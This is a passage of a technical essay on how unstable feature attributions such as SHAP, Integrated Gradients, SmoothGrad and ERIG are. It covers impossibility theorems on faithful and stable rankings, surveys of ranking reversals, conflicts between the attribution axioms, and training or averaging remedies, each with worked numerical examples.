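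The practical danger is for people who use a network to learn about the climate as well as forecast it. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that when researchers use attributions to select a model's inputs, the model can keep its skill without reflecting the right physical mechanism, particularly if the inputs they kept are correlated with those they dropped.

### A theorem about rankings

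Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads drew a general conclusion from such disagreements. The central theorem of *The Attribution Impossibility* is that no ranking of features can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model gives $j$ the larger attribution.
- It is stable if it is the same ranking for every model that training might produce.
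- It is complete if it has no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom for attributions.)

The premise is that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which $j$ gets more credit than $k$ and another in which $k$ gets more than $j$.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it has no ties, it ranks one of the two features above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Because it is stable, it does so for every model. But by the premise, some model gives $k$ more credit, and a ranking faithful to that model must rank $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction. The researchers verified the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

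The argument depends on whether its premise is true of real models. The paper derives the premise for features that could be swapped without changing the distribution of the data, and for training procedures with no built-in preference between them. Each order then has a probability of one half. Correlation alone does not make the two orders equally likely. In the breast cancer data, the largest perimeter and the largest area of a tumour's cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar average SHAP values (0.940 and 0.901), and their order flipped 48% of the time across 50 boosted models. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but differ in importance, and their order flipped 2% of the time.

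Two independent features with equal effects are also ranked in random order, although the paper lists zero correlation as a way to avoid this. If both coefficients in the earlier least-squares table were 0.5, each order would have a 50% chance in every row. Correlation matters because it can hide larger real differences. At $r = 0.99$, the noise in the difference is ten times what it is at $r = 0$, so the gap between the features must be ten times as large to be detected equally reliably.

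The paper's simulations are consistent with this. At a correlation of 0.5, boosted models always ordered two features correctly if their coefficients differed by 0.2. At 0.95, the order flipped 44% of the time even when the coefficients differed by 0.5. The correlation at which the order becomes unreliable is unclear, because for a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, the flip rate is 48% in one of the paper's tables and 0% in another.

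Stability in this sense is also a demanding requirement, and someone who wants to know what one deployed model does doesn't need a ranking that fits every other model too. The paper accepts this, and notes that a fixed program with a fixed seed gives a reproducible ranking. When the researchers turned off random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 seeds produced the same ranking. But fixing the seed only hides the ambiguity, because when they kept it fixed and changed which 80% of the rows each model was trained on, 45 pairs of features became unstable.

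### How common reversals are

To see how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard benchmark collection. For each dataset, they trained 20 boosted models with different seeds and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value on a fixed set of up to 500 rows. They counted a dataset as unstable if it had any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 (in either direction) that more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) ranked in the less common order. They found that 52 datasets, or 68%, were unstable.

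That figure counts a dataset as unstable if even one correlated pair is unstable, including a pair near the bottom of the ranking. A dataset with 100 features can have hundreds of correlated pairs, so datasets with more features are more likely to count as unstable. Of the 43 datasets with at least 20 features, 40 were unstable, compared with only 12 of the 34 smaller ones. The survey does not report how often uncorrelated pairs reversed, so it cannot show how much of the instability is due to correlation.

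The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true minority rate is just 10%. The definition can also overcount. A pair with a true rate of 5% should not count, but the paper calculates a 7.5% chance that it will. With 20 such pairs, the chance that at least one is counted is about 79% if they vary independently. The result also depends somewhat on the model's settings. When the researchers retested eight datasets with three configurations, they found five unstable datasets with one configuration, four with another and six with the third.

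### From global rankings to single predictions

Most of these results concern global importance, averaged over many rows, while a loan applicant gets an explanation of one prediction. The theorem extends easily to single predictions. If two models order the attributions for one applicant differently, no ranking without ties can be faithful to both.

The paper also argues that rankings for single predictions are, on average, at least as unstable as global ones, because averaging over rows removes some of the variation between models. This is reasonable for the size of the variation, but it does not follow that the global ranking is at least as stable. Take two independent features, each with mean 0 and a coefficient close to 1. Either feature is about equally likely to rank first globally in a given model. But at the input (3, 0.1), $x_1$ gets about 3 and $x_2$ about 0.1 in every model, so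 $x_1$ always ranks first for that prediction.

A simulation of loan decisions gives a more direct estimate. It used 10,000 applications, 25 boosted models, five income features (such as salary and bonus) with correlations of 0.7, and three unrelated features. Of the 6,602 applicants the models rejected, 43% would get a different main reason depending on which model the lender used. The most common swap was between salary and bonus.

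In the paper's best-known example, retraining changes a lender's stated reason from low income to a high debt-to-income ratio about half the time, but this is an illustration rather than a measured result. In an artificial dataset where these two features had a correlation of 0.99, their order flipped in 8% of cases. The researchers also tested data on 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. The strongest correlation was 0.86, between a borrower's age and the length of their credit history, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, and the test found no unstable pairs.

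## Which axioms conflict when attributions must be stable

Some of the instability comes from the axioms themselves, so better software cannot remove it. Suppose $x_1 = x_2$ in every realistic input, and compare the models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0).

1. Both outputs rise from 0 to 1 and each model ignores one feature, so completeness and the dummy axiom force the attributions (1, 0) for $f = x_1$ and (0, 1) for $f = x_2$.
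2. The two models make the same prediction for every realistic input, so if models that agree on the data must get equal attributions, these two must.
3. But (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ, so no method can meet all three requirements.

Lin and colleagues call the requirement in the second line strong implementation invariance. Their weak version causes no conflict here, because the models give different outputs at the unrealistic input (1, 0). The theorem that no ranking is faithful, stable and complete has a similar proof but concerns only the order of the features.

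A method can satisfy any two of the three requirements. The table shows what happens if the features average 0.

| Method | $f = x_1$ | $f = x_2$ | Violated requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP, SHAP with a fixed baseline, IG | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Strong implementation invariance |
| Conditional SHAP | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | Dummy axiom |
| Conditional leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Completeness |

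Leave-one-out scores a feature by how much the expected prediction drops when that feature is missing. If two features each determine the other, the conditional form gives both a score of zero, because the value of the missing feature can be inferred from the one that remains.

The dummy axiom is more useful to someone who maintains the model. If the sensor that records $x_1$ fails, $f = x_1$ breaks and $f = x_2$ does not, but an explanation that satisfies strong invariance cannot show this difference. Strong invariance makes more sense for someone who reads attributions as facts about the data, since those facts should stay the same when retraining doesn't change the predictions. Lin and colleagues say only that strong invariance is perhaps reasonable.

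Strictly, the conflict occurs only when the features are exact duplicates. If they are standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.99, every input is possible, so the two models no longer agree everywhere. But their predictions typically differ by only 0.14 and are identical at (1, 1), where completeness and the dummy axiom still require opposite attributions.

Lin and colleagues give a bound for such changes of model:

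$$\lVert \phi(f, x) - \phi(f', x)\rVert \le 2\sqrt{d}\;\max |f - f'|$$

For conditional SHAP, the maximum is taken over the data manifold only. In the duplicate example it is 0, so both models must have the same attributions. For marginal SHAP and SHAP with a fixed baseline, the maximum is taken over all inputs. If each feature can range from −1 to 1, the models differ by 2 at (1, −1), and the actual change of 1.4 is well below the bound of 5.7.

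Disagreement between models off the manifold can affect the attributions more when SHAP queries the models there more often. Suppose two models of a probability agree on realistic inputs, but 10% of the inputs filled in for some team are unrealistic. The team's value can then differ between the models by up to 0.1. Lin and colleagues tested pairs of logistic regressions that nearly agreed on the manifold and found conditional SHAP the more stable version, as the bound suggests. But conditional SHAP also has the weaker guarantee against input changes, so choosing a value function involves a tradeoff between stability under model changes and stability under input changes.

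### What completeness costs

With a single feature, as in the earlier example $x(4-x)$, completeness fixes the attribution at $f(x) - f(x')$ whatever the slope at $x$. Here are three more models, with baseline 0 and input 3:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 3 | Attribution | Slope at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| $\min(2x,\, 6-x)$ | 0 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| $\max(x,\, 3-x)$ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

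At input 3 with baseline 0, the models $x$ and $\min(2x, 6-x)$ both have attribution 3, but their slopes are 1 and $-1$. The models $x$ and $\max(x, 3-x)$ are identical for every input above 1.5, yet their attributions at the same input and baseline are 3 and 0. A model's slope at an input therefore can't be inferred from its SHAP or IG attribution.

Bilodeau and colleagues turned this into a general theorem about questions like "what happens to the output if this feature moves a little?" A rejected applicant might ask this about income, and an engineer might ask it about a watermark on an X-ray, which a diagnostic model should ignore.

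The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity. This form of linearity requires that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. IG and marginal SHAP satisfy both conditions. Conditional SHAP with correlated features is not covered because it can give a nonzero attribution to a feature whose function is zero, but the one-feature table still applies to it.

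The result requires two further assumptions. First, the baseline, or at least part of the baseline distribution, must lie outside the small range of feature values in question. For a training distribution, one row outside that range is enough. Second, the model class must be able to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with a simple piecewise-linear shape outside it, as ReLU networks of moderate size can. The result still holds if the models' Lipschitz constants are limited.

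Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that raising the feature raises the output, and the alternative that raising the feature lowers the output. The user sees only the attributions and applies a rule, possibly randomised, to decide whether to reject the null. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, each for the model in the class where that probability is lowest.

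The main step in the proof is that, for any local behaviour and any attribution value, the class contains a model that has both. One can therefore pick a model that satisfies the null and another that satisfies the alternative, with the same attribution, as with $x$ and $\min(2x, 6-x)$. The rule gets the same information in both cases, so it rejects with the same probability $p$. Specificity is then at most $1-p$ and sensitivity at most $p$, which gives

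$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin flip that ignores the attributions already reaches 1.

Gradients can do better if the neighbourhood is small enough for the model to be nearly linear inside it. Bilodeau and colleagues state this with a single neighbourhood size for a whole class of models. Their statement needs an extra condition, such as a limit on curvature, because a model can be flat at $x$ and steep just beyond it.

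The theorem is a worst-case result, so the paper also examines how often attributions mislead on average, in a class of models too simple for the theorem to cover. Each model is $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the input is 1. If $x^n$ averages between 1/2 and 1 over the baseline distribution, the attribution and the slope provably have opposite signs for between a quarter and half of the models. For example, if $n = 2$ and the baseline distribution has a mean of 0 and an average square of 0.75, the attribution is $a/4 - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. The signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

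The published statement omits the condition that the baseline distribution has mean 0, and does not hold without it. With a single baseline at 0.87, the signs differ for only about 1% of the models. A baseline this close to the input makes the attribution almost local, so requiring completeness has almost no drawback.

### The experiments on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues tested real networks because these are not chosen to make an explanation fail. They used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in E. coli and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks with different random seeds for each dataset. The classifiers' average test accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%.

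For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the network's output at 20 points. From these outputs, they determined the true answers to whether raising the feature gives a higher average output than lowering it, and whether the output varies unusually much, above the 80th percentile of such variations. They then tried to predict these answers from the attributions, using 40 different thresholds, and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate.

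SHAP and IG performed close to random guessing in almost all of these plots. On the tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better, but not reliably. On the images, every method was close to random guessing. Moving features by as little as 1% or as much as 50% of their range gave similar results.

The test of direction penalized SHAP more than necessary because it took a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature raises the output. For the linear model $f = 2x$ with an average input of 0, SHAP gives −2 at $x = -1$, so this interpretation is wrong for every below-average input. Dividing the attribution by the feature's difference from its average recovers the slope of 2. IG with an all-zero baseline has the same problem on the tabular data, where zero was the average. IG with every feature at its minimum avoids the problem because no input lies below the minimum,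 and that baseline generally worked better. Some of the failure in the experiments therefore probably comes from how the test interpreted the attributions. This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which allows any way of interpreting them.

The impossibility result concerns only the worst case. It rules out a guarantee for all models in a rich class, but does not show that attributions mislead for most trained networks. Someone who knows that the model is linear can recover its slopes exactly.

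Someone who knows less can query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, given a limit on the model's Lipschitz constant, they can answer the watermark question as reliably as they want by evaluating the model at enough random points near the input. For ten pixels and a constant of 1, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a 1% change in output with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

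Completeness is worth requiring when the shares have to add up, as when an insurer divides a premium among driving history, vehicle type and location. An applicant who asks what to change needs to know how the model's output would respond to each change, which completeness does not guarantee.

Requiring stable attributions can also conflict with giving good advice. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose score is below −1 or above 1. The shortest way to approval is to raise the score for an applicant at 0.1, and to lower it for one at −0.1. If the sign of the attribution gives the direction and the attribution changes continuously, it must be 0 somewhere in between. An applicant there gets no advice, even though either raising or lowering the score would work. Hidde Fokkema, Rianne de Heide and Tim van Erven proved in 2022 that continuous attribution methods can fail in this way near a decision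 boundary.

### Attributions that depend only on the local piece

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function $w \cdot x + b$ within each one. If attributions depend only on $w$ and $b$, the explanation stays the same throughout each region. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) calls this property weak dependence. The gradient has it, but the paper proves that no attribution method can satisfy both weak dependence and completeness for piecewise-linear models in general.

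If completeness means that attributions sum to the change in output, it conflicts directly with stability, because within a region the sum stays fixed while the output varies. Srinivas and Fleuret use a much weaker definition, under which a method is complete if some formula recovers the change in output between two points from those points and the attributions at each. The gradient of a single linear model meets this definition because $w \cdot (x - x')$ is exactly that change.

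When a model has several linear pieces, attributions based only on local slopes can fail to account for the change in its output. For example, one model could be $f = x$, and another could equal $x$ near 0 and $x + 1$ near 3, with a steep ramp in between. Both have slope 1 at 0 and at 3, but between those points the first model's output rises by 3 and the second's by 4. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that this happens because a linear piece in $D$ features has $D$ weights and an offset, which is one more number than $D$ attributions can represent.

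Their illustration for IG works with this function, a continuous version of the one they use:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2\max(0,\, x_1 - 1) + 3x_2 - 2\max(0,\, x_2 - 1)$$

If both features exceed 1, this equals $3x_1 + x_2$, so the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. With baseline (0, 0), IG gives:

| Input | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
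| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The ranking reverses although the local formula never changes. SHAP with the same baseline gives the same numbers because the function is a sum of one-feature functions. The result at (1.5, 1.5), which Srinivas and Fleuret call counter-intuitive, correctly describes how the output built up from the baseline, since most of that path lies where $x_2$ has the steeper slope.

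Weak dependence also does not guarantee stability. An attribution that is constant within each region can change only by jumping at a border. In a network with many small regions, a slight change to the input can cross several borders.

Srinivas and Fleuret's way out is to attribute part of the output to the network's bias terms, the constants added in each layer. For a ReLU network with biases $b$,

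$$f(x) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b$$

This full-gradient decomposition satisfies both requirements. For the earlier function $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ at $x = 2$, where the slope is zero, the feature gets 0 and the biases get the entire output of 1. This attribution is exact, but a loan applicant would learn nothing from it. For image networks, the researchers add the bias terms back onto the pixels to make a picture, which they describe as approximate.

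### How the axioms limit noise

SHAP attributions are weighted sums of the $2^d$ team values, and the weights determine how errors in those values add up. Lin and colleagues compare Shapley values with two alternatives. The Banzhaf value averages a feature's contribution over all teams of the other features, weighting each team equally. Leave-one-out uses only the feature's contribution to the team of all other features. For the function $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with baseline 0, each feature has an attribution of 1/3 under Shapley, 1/4 under Banzhaf and 1 under leave-one-out. Only the Shapley values sum to the output of 1.

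If a change moves every team value by at most $t$, the attributions from any of the three methods move by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,t$. The factor $2\sqrt{d}$ also appears in the input-perturbation bound. Lin and colleagues prove that it is the same for every weighted sum that keeps each attribution between the feature's smallest and largest contribution.

The methods differ when we measure total error as the square root of the sum of squared errors over all teams. The table gives the largest factor by which each method can multiply this total.

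| Features | Leave-one-out, $\sqrt{d+1}$ | Shapley, $\sqrt{2/d}$ | Banzhaf, $2^{1-d/2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.24 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.45 | 0.063 |
| 20 | 4.58 | 0.32 | 0.002 |

Among the weighted sums that keep attributions within this range and treat features symmetrically, Banzhaf has the smallest factor and leave-one-out the largest. Requiring completeness instead of symmetry rules out both methods. Shapley then has the smallest factor, and the largest is just under 2. Methods that add the features in one fixed order have this largest factor. These include asymmetric Shapley values when the causal order is fully known. With ten features, requiring that order raises the factor from 0.45 to 1.98.

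Banzhaf values give up completeness to reduce noise, which helps only if the features interact little. Take a product of ten features, all equal to 1, with baseline 0, and suppose that each of the 1,024 team values has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each feature's Shapley attribution is 0.1, with a standard error of 0.0022, or 2% of the attribution. Its Banzhaf attribution is 0.0020, with a smaller standard error of 0.0006, but that is 32% of the attribution. For a sum of ten features, both methods give the same attributions, and the Banzhaf standard error is less than a third of the Shapley one.

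### The reliability axioms of 2026

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* proposes four axioms that deal directly with change:

- A small change to the input causes at most a proportionally small change in the attributions.
- As one feature becomes a copy of another, the explanation approaches the one for a single merged feature.
- A small update to the model causes only a small change in the attributions.
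- A small shift in the population causes only a small shift in the average attributions.

The input axiom is weak because any finite Lipschitz constant satisfies it, however large. The sharpest softplus model in the earlier table satisfies it, even though its IG attributions almost swap when the features move by 0.01. The population axiom adds little, because if attributions have a Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs, their average cannot move by more than that constant times the distance between the populations. The population axiom also allows large changes in individual attributions as long as they cancel in the average.

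The model axiom is reasonable for successive versions of one network. It doesn't keep attributions stable when a network is retrained from a new random start, because retraining can produce very different parameters with nearly the same predictions. Attributions can also be too stable, since an explanation that stays the same when the model changes is not explaining the model. Lin and colleagues tested for this by progressively randomising the parameters of a network trained to predict wine quality. Attributions from methods that remove features, such as SHAP, lost their resemblance to the originals faster than IG's did, which favours SHAP.

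The redundancy axiom is the most demanding, and the paper uses it in two senses. The formal definition removes the copy's attribution and compares the remaining attributions with those computed after merging the two features. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1), where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are copies, the merged feature should get 2, so whichever feature remains must already have 2. Unless the method arbitrarily favours one feature, both need 2, and the attributions then total 4 for an output of 2, which contradicts completeness.

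Elsewhere the axiom means that duplicates should get equal attributions. The single model $f = x_1$, where $x_2$ duplicates $x_1$, is enough to show that this contradicts completeness and the dummy axiom. The dummy axiom gives $x_2$ zero, so $x_1$ must also get zero, but completeness requires a total of 1.

The paper's example does not prove its claim that SHAP violates the redundancy axiom. The example uses a function of the form $h(x_1) + h(x_2) + \lambda x_1x_2$, which is symmetric in the two features, so the gap between their SHAP values shrinks to zero as they become copies of each other. A linear model with unequal weights does show a violation, and the paper itself uses one in its argument against DeepLIFT. For $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ at (1, 1), with features that average 0, marginal SHAP gives 0.9 and 0.1 however close the correlation is to 1. Conditional SHAP for Gaussian features gives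 0.504 and 0.496 at a correlation of 0.99, and the difference shrinks to zero as the correlation approaches 1. Marginal SHAP therefore violates the axiom, but the blanket claim about exact Shapley values is false.

MCIR, which the same researchers introduced earlier, is the only method the paper credits with satisfying all four axioms. It scores a feature by the information it adds beyond its most correlated neighbours. Two exact copies of a feature therefore both score zero, as they do under conditional leave-one-out, even if they are the only features that matter.

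A constant explanation scores perfectly here, as it does on the earlier stability measures. In one of the paper's tests, the features selected by the constant explanation explained none of the variance in the target. Gradient times input scored only 0.21 for stability over time, but its features explained 87% of the variance. Stability axioms make sense only for explanations that already describe the model, and only if they compare changes in the explanation with changes in the model's output.

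### When stable SHAP values carry information

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proposes a minimum test for any explanation. Someone who knows one of a model's predictions can narrow the model down to the set of functions consistent with that prediction. An explanation is informative if it reduces the complexity of this set, measured by how well functions in the set can match random labels of +1 and −1 at $n$ random inputs.

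Gradients are provably not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is provably not informative if the model could be any decision tree. The result holds for gradients because a differentiable function can have any slope at $x$ and still take any values at $n$ other points.

A similar argument works for marginal SHAP. Apart from the overall average, SHAP depends only on the model's outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with $x$. When features are continuous, random test points almost never share a value with $x$. A tree can isolate thin slices around the feature values of $x$, set its outputs there so that the SHAP values stay the same, and output almost anything elsewhere. The same SHAP values are therefore compatible with any behaviour at the test points.

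A guarantee of stability changes this. In the work on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues add two things to the SHAP values: a region around $x$ that has positive probability, and a tolerance $\varepsilon_j$ by which feature $j$'s attribution may vary in that region. For trees or continuous functions with outputs between 0 and 1, they prove that the combined explanation is informative if

$$\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_d < f(x) \quad\text{or}\quad \varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_d < 1 - f(x)$$

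Under completeness, the prediction can change by at most the sum of the tolerances, which rules out functions that reach 0 or 1 in the region.

This requirement is easy to meet. If the prediction is 0.6 and each of ten features has a tolerance of 0.05, the explanation counts as informative even though the prediction could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1 in the region. The proof uses only the sum of the attributions. A statement that the prediction stays between 0.4 and 0.8 for similar patients would also meet the requirement, without any SHAP values.

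Whether the individual shares mean something depends on how much a feature's SHAP value still varies within the region once that feature's own value is known. Günther and colleagues prove that if this remaining variance is at most $\varepsilon$ for every feature, a sum of one-feature functions approximates the model there with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features and a remaining standard deviation of 0.01 each, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.1. The SHAP value for age can then rise steeply with age, which violates a strict stability axiom, and still correctly describe how the prediction responds to age.

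## What makes attributions more stable, and at what cost

SHAP values change slowly with the input if the model's output does too. For IG, the model's gradient must also change slowly. Retraining the model can aim for both properties. When the model is already finished, people explaining it can change the attribution method or report something less precise than exact numbers.

### Changing the model

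The simplest option is weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights during training. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so reducing the constant of each of four layers by 10% lowers this upper bound by 34%. Lin and colleagues trained networks with increasing weight decay and found that their attributions became more robust to input changes. As with the Lipschitz limits that Khan and colleagues tested, scale alone can produce part of such a gain. Extreme weight decay gives a constant model, whose attributions are zero for every input.

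Several other remedies aim to reduce curvature. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks from scratch on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, and compared six remedies with ordinary training. For 500 images, they searched for the small input change that turned the attribution map furthest from its original direction. Their score is essentially the distance between the two maps after rescaling both to magnitude 1, so it is 0 if the map keeps its direction and 2 if it reverses. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

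| Training | Accuracy | Score, plain gradient | Score, IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Softplus units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Softplus units swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 79% | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

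Swapping softplus units into a trained ResNet-50 made its attributions perfectly stable but reduced its accuracy to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. Training with softplus from the start reduced accuracy only slightly. The gradient penalty, which raises the training loss in proportion to the squared size of the input gradient, gave the best accuracy but made training about four times as slow. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to raise the network's error as much as possible, made IG more stable than the gradient penalty did. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights around which the error stays low, but it made IG less stable than ordinary training did.

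IG had less room to improve than plain gradients because its score under ordinary training was already only 0.10. The search also hardly penalized changes in the prediction, so some of the change in attributions may have correctly reflected a different output.

The researchers themselves propose the high learning rate, which adds no computation. A model with a single weight $w$ and an error of $\tfrac12 h w^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, shows why it may work. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ to $(1-\eta h)\,w$, which is closer to the minimum only if $h < 2/\eta$. A higher learning rate therefore prevents training from settling in sharply curved minima.

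That argument concerns curvature with respect to the weights, while attributions depend on the inputs, but the two are related. For a single unit $g(w \cdot x)$, the gradient is $g'x$ with respect to the weights and $g'w$ with respect to the inputs, so limiting one limits the other as long as the weights do not grow. The proof for deep networks makes a similar assumption, which the researchers checked on a three-layer network. They also tried weight decay and found that the learning rate mattered far more.

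The gap between 77% and 83% accuracy probably understates how much accuracy the method loses, because the researchers gave ordinary training a conservative learning rate so that all the methods they compared could use the same one. On a vision transformer, a high learning rate made training unstable until they reduced it tenfold for the final layer. They leave large pretrained networks, which many people need to explain, to future work.

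Adversarial training can reduce accuracy much more than it did here. When Bhusal and colleagues used it, also on Imagenette but with a different set-up, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points. Their own method adds feature-map smoothing to adversarial training. After the network's first block, it blurs each feature map with a Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. The last three columns below give relative output stability for IG (lower is better).

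| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | Accuracy, with smoothing | IG, ordinary | IG, adversarial | IG, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training made the attribution maps sparser and more similar under random noise, and smoothing made them more similar still. But relative output stability got worse, and smoothing recovered only part of the loss. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations of adversarially trained networks can fluctuate even when the output hardly changes. The measure may be partly responsible, because it divides by the change in the model's raw scores. Adversarial training shrinks that change, so the ratio can rise even if the attributions move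 less.

They also showed plain gradient maps from all three kinds of network to 65 graduate students. On a five-point scale, average trust in the classification was 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. Participants put more trust in networks that were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary images, so a cleaner map can mislead people about how far to rely on the model.

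### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad leaves the model alone and averages its gradient over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. If two inputs are close together, their clouds of noisy copies mostly overlap, and only the parts that do not overlap can make the averages differ. The total variation distance between the clouds is at most $\lVert x-y\rVert/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, and no two gradients differ by more than $2L_f$, so the averaged gradient $h$ satisfies

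$$\lVert h(x) - h(y)\rVert \le \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{L_f}{\sigma}\,\lVert x - y\rVert$$

Sushant Agarwal, Shahin Jabbari and colleagues proved a bound of this kind in 2021. The bound does not require limited curvature, so it covers ReLU networks. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the plain gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) between the inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1). With $\sigma = 0.1$, the averaged gradient changes only from (0.53, 0.47) to (0.47, 0.53).

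Adding more noise makes the attributions more stable, but they then describe a blurrier version of the model. At (1, 0.8), the averaged gradient gives $x_2$ a slope of 0.08, although small changes in $x_2$ have no effect there. The average also has sampling error. With the usual 50 copies, the standard error in the first example is 0.07, which is larger than the change of 0.06 between the two inputs. Reusing the same noise for both inputs avoids most of this problem.

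### Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients

Alongside their comparison of IG variants on six ImageNet classifiers, Myana, Jha and Wu introduced a method of their own, Entropy-Regularized IG (ERIG), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. It follows IG's straight path, but at each step $k$ it divides the change in output among the features by weight:

$$\mathrm{ERIG}_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\bigl[f(x^{(k)}) - f(x^{(k-1)})\bigr], \qquad w_i^{(k)} = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

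Here $x^{(k)}$ is a point on the path, $g_i$ is feature $i$'s slope there, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature gives nearly all the weight to the features with the steepest slopes, while a high one spreads it almost evenly. The weights at each step sum to 1, so completeness holds however few steps the software takes, and a completeness check can no longer show whether it took too few.

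The paper bounds the change in ERIG's attributions by the earlier IG bound multiplied by $1 + R(\tau)$, where

$$R(\tau) = \frac{L_f^2 L_g D}{2\tau\,(L_f + \tfrac12 L_g D)}$$

plus a term that vanishes for tiny input changes. A higher temperature shrinks $R$, but never below zero. ERIG's bound is therefore no lower than IG's at any temperature, and the theorem does not show that ERIG is the more stable method. The case for it rests on the experiments.

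With $\tau = 3$, ERIG's max sensitivity was between 31 and 200 times lower than that of the best existing method, depending on the network. Its relative input stability score was only between 1.4 times (ViT-Base) and 13 times (DeiT3) lower. The gap between the two metrics is mostly due to the scale of the attributions. On ResNet101, ERIG's max sensitivity was about 8,000 times lower than IG's and its relative score 28 times lower, which implies that its attribution maps had roughly 1/280 the magnitude of IG's. Since both methods' attributions sum to the same total, ERIG must spread that total far more evenly, with less cancellation between positive and negative values. At very high temperatures, ERIG's attributions would become the equal split described earlier, which is stable but uninformative.

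At $\tau = 3$, the ranking of pixels by attribution was still informative. ERIG matched the best existing method in tests that reveal or remove pixels in order of attribution. It was also better at locating the object. On ResNet101, the average overlap between highlighted pixels and the object was 0.16 for ERIG, compared with 0.13 for SmoothGrad and 0.08 for IG. But these tests use only the order of the pixels or a rescaled map, so they cannot detect credit that ERIG gives equally to every pixel. Each ERIG step also takes about 25% longer than an IG step.

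That credit matters when people read the numbers as shares. For $f = x_1$ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the gradient is (1, 0) everywhere. With $\tau = 3$, the weights are

$$\frac{e^{1/3}}{e^{1/3}+1} \approx 0.58 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{e^{1/3}+1} \approx 0.42$$

so a feature that the model never uses gets 42% of the credit, which violates the dummy axiom. ERIG also violates linearity. For $3x_1$, the attributions are 2.86 and 0.14, not three times 0.58 and 0.42. Changing a feature's units can have the same effect, because it changes the slope.

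ERIG also can't show that features have opposing effects. For $x_1 - x_2$ at (2, 1), IG gives 2 and −1, while ERIG gives 1/2 to each. ERIG doesn't remove the jumps caused by kinks either. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the attributions still swap from (0.58, 0.42) to (0.42, 0.58) between two inputs on opposite sides of the line $x_1 = x_2$, however close they are to it. ERIG may be good for drawing heat maps, but these errors would be serious in a statement of reasons for a loan applicant.

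### Certified attributions

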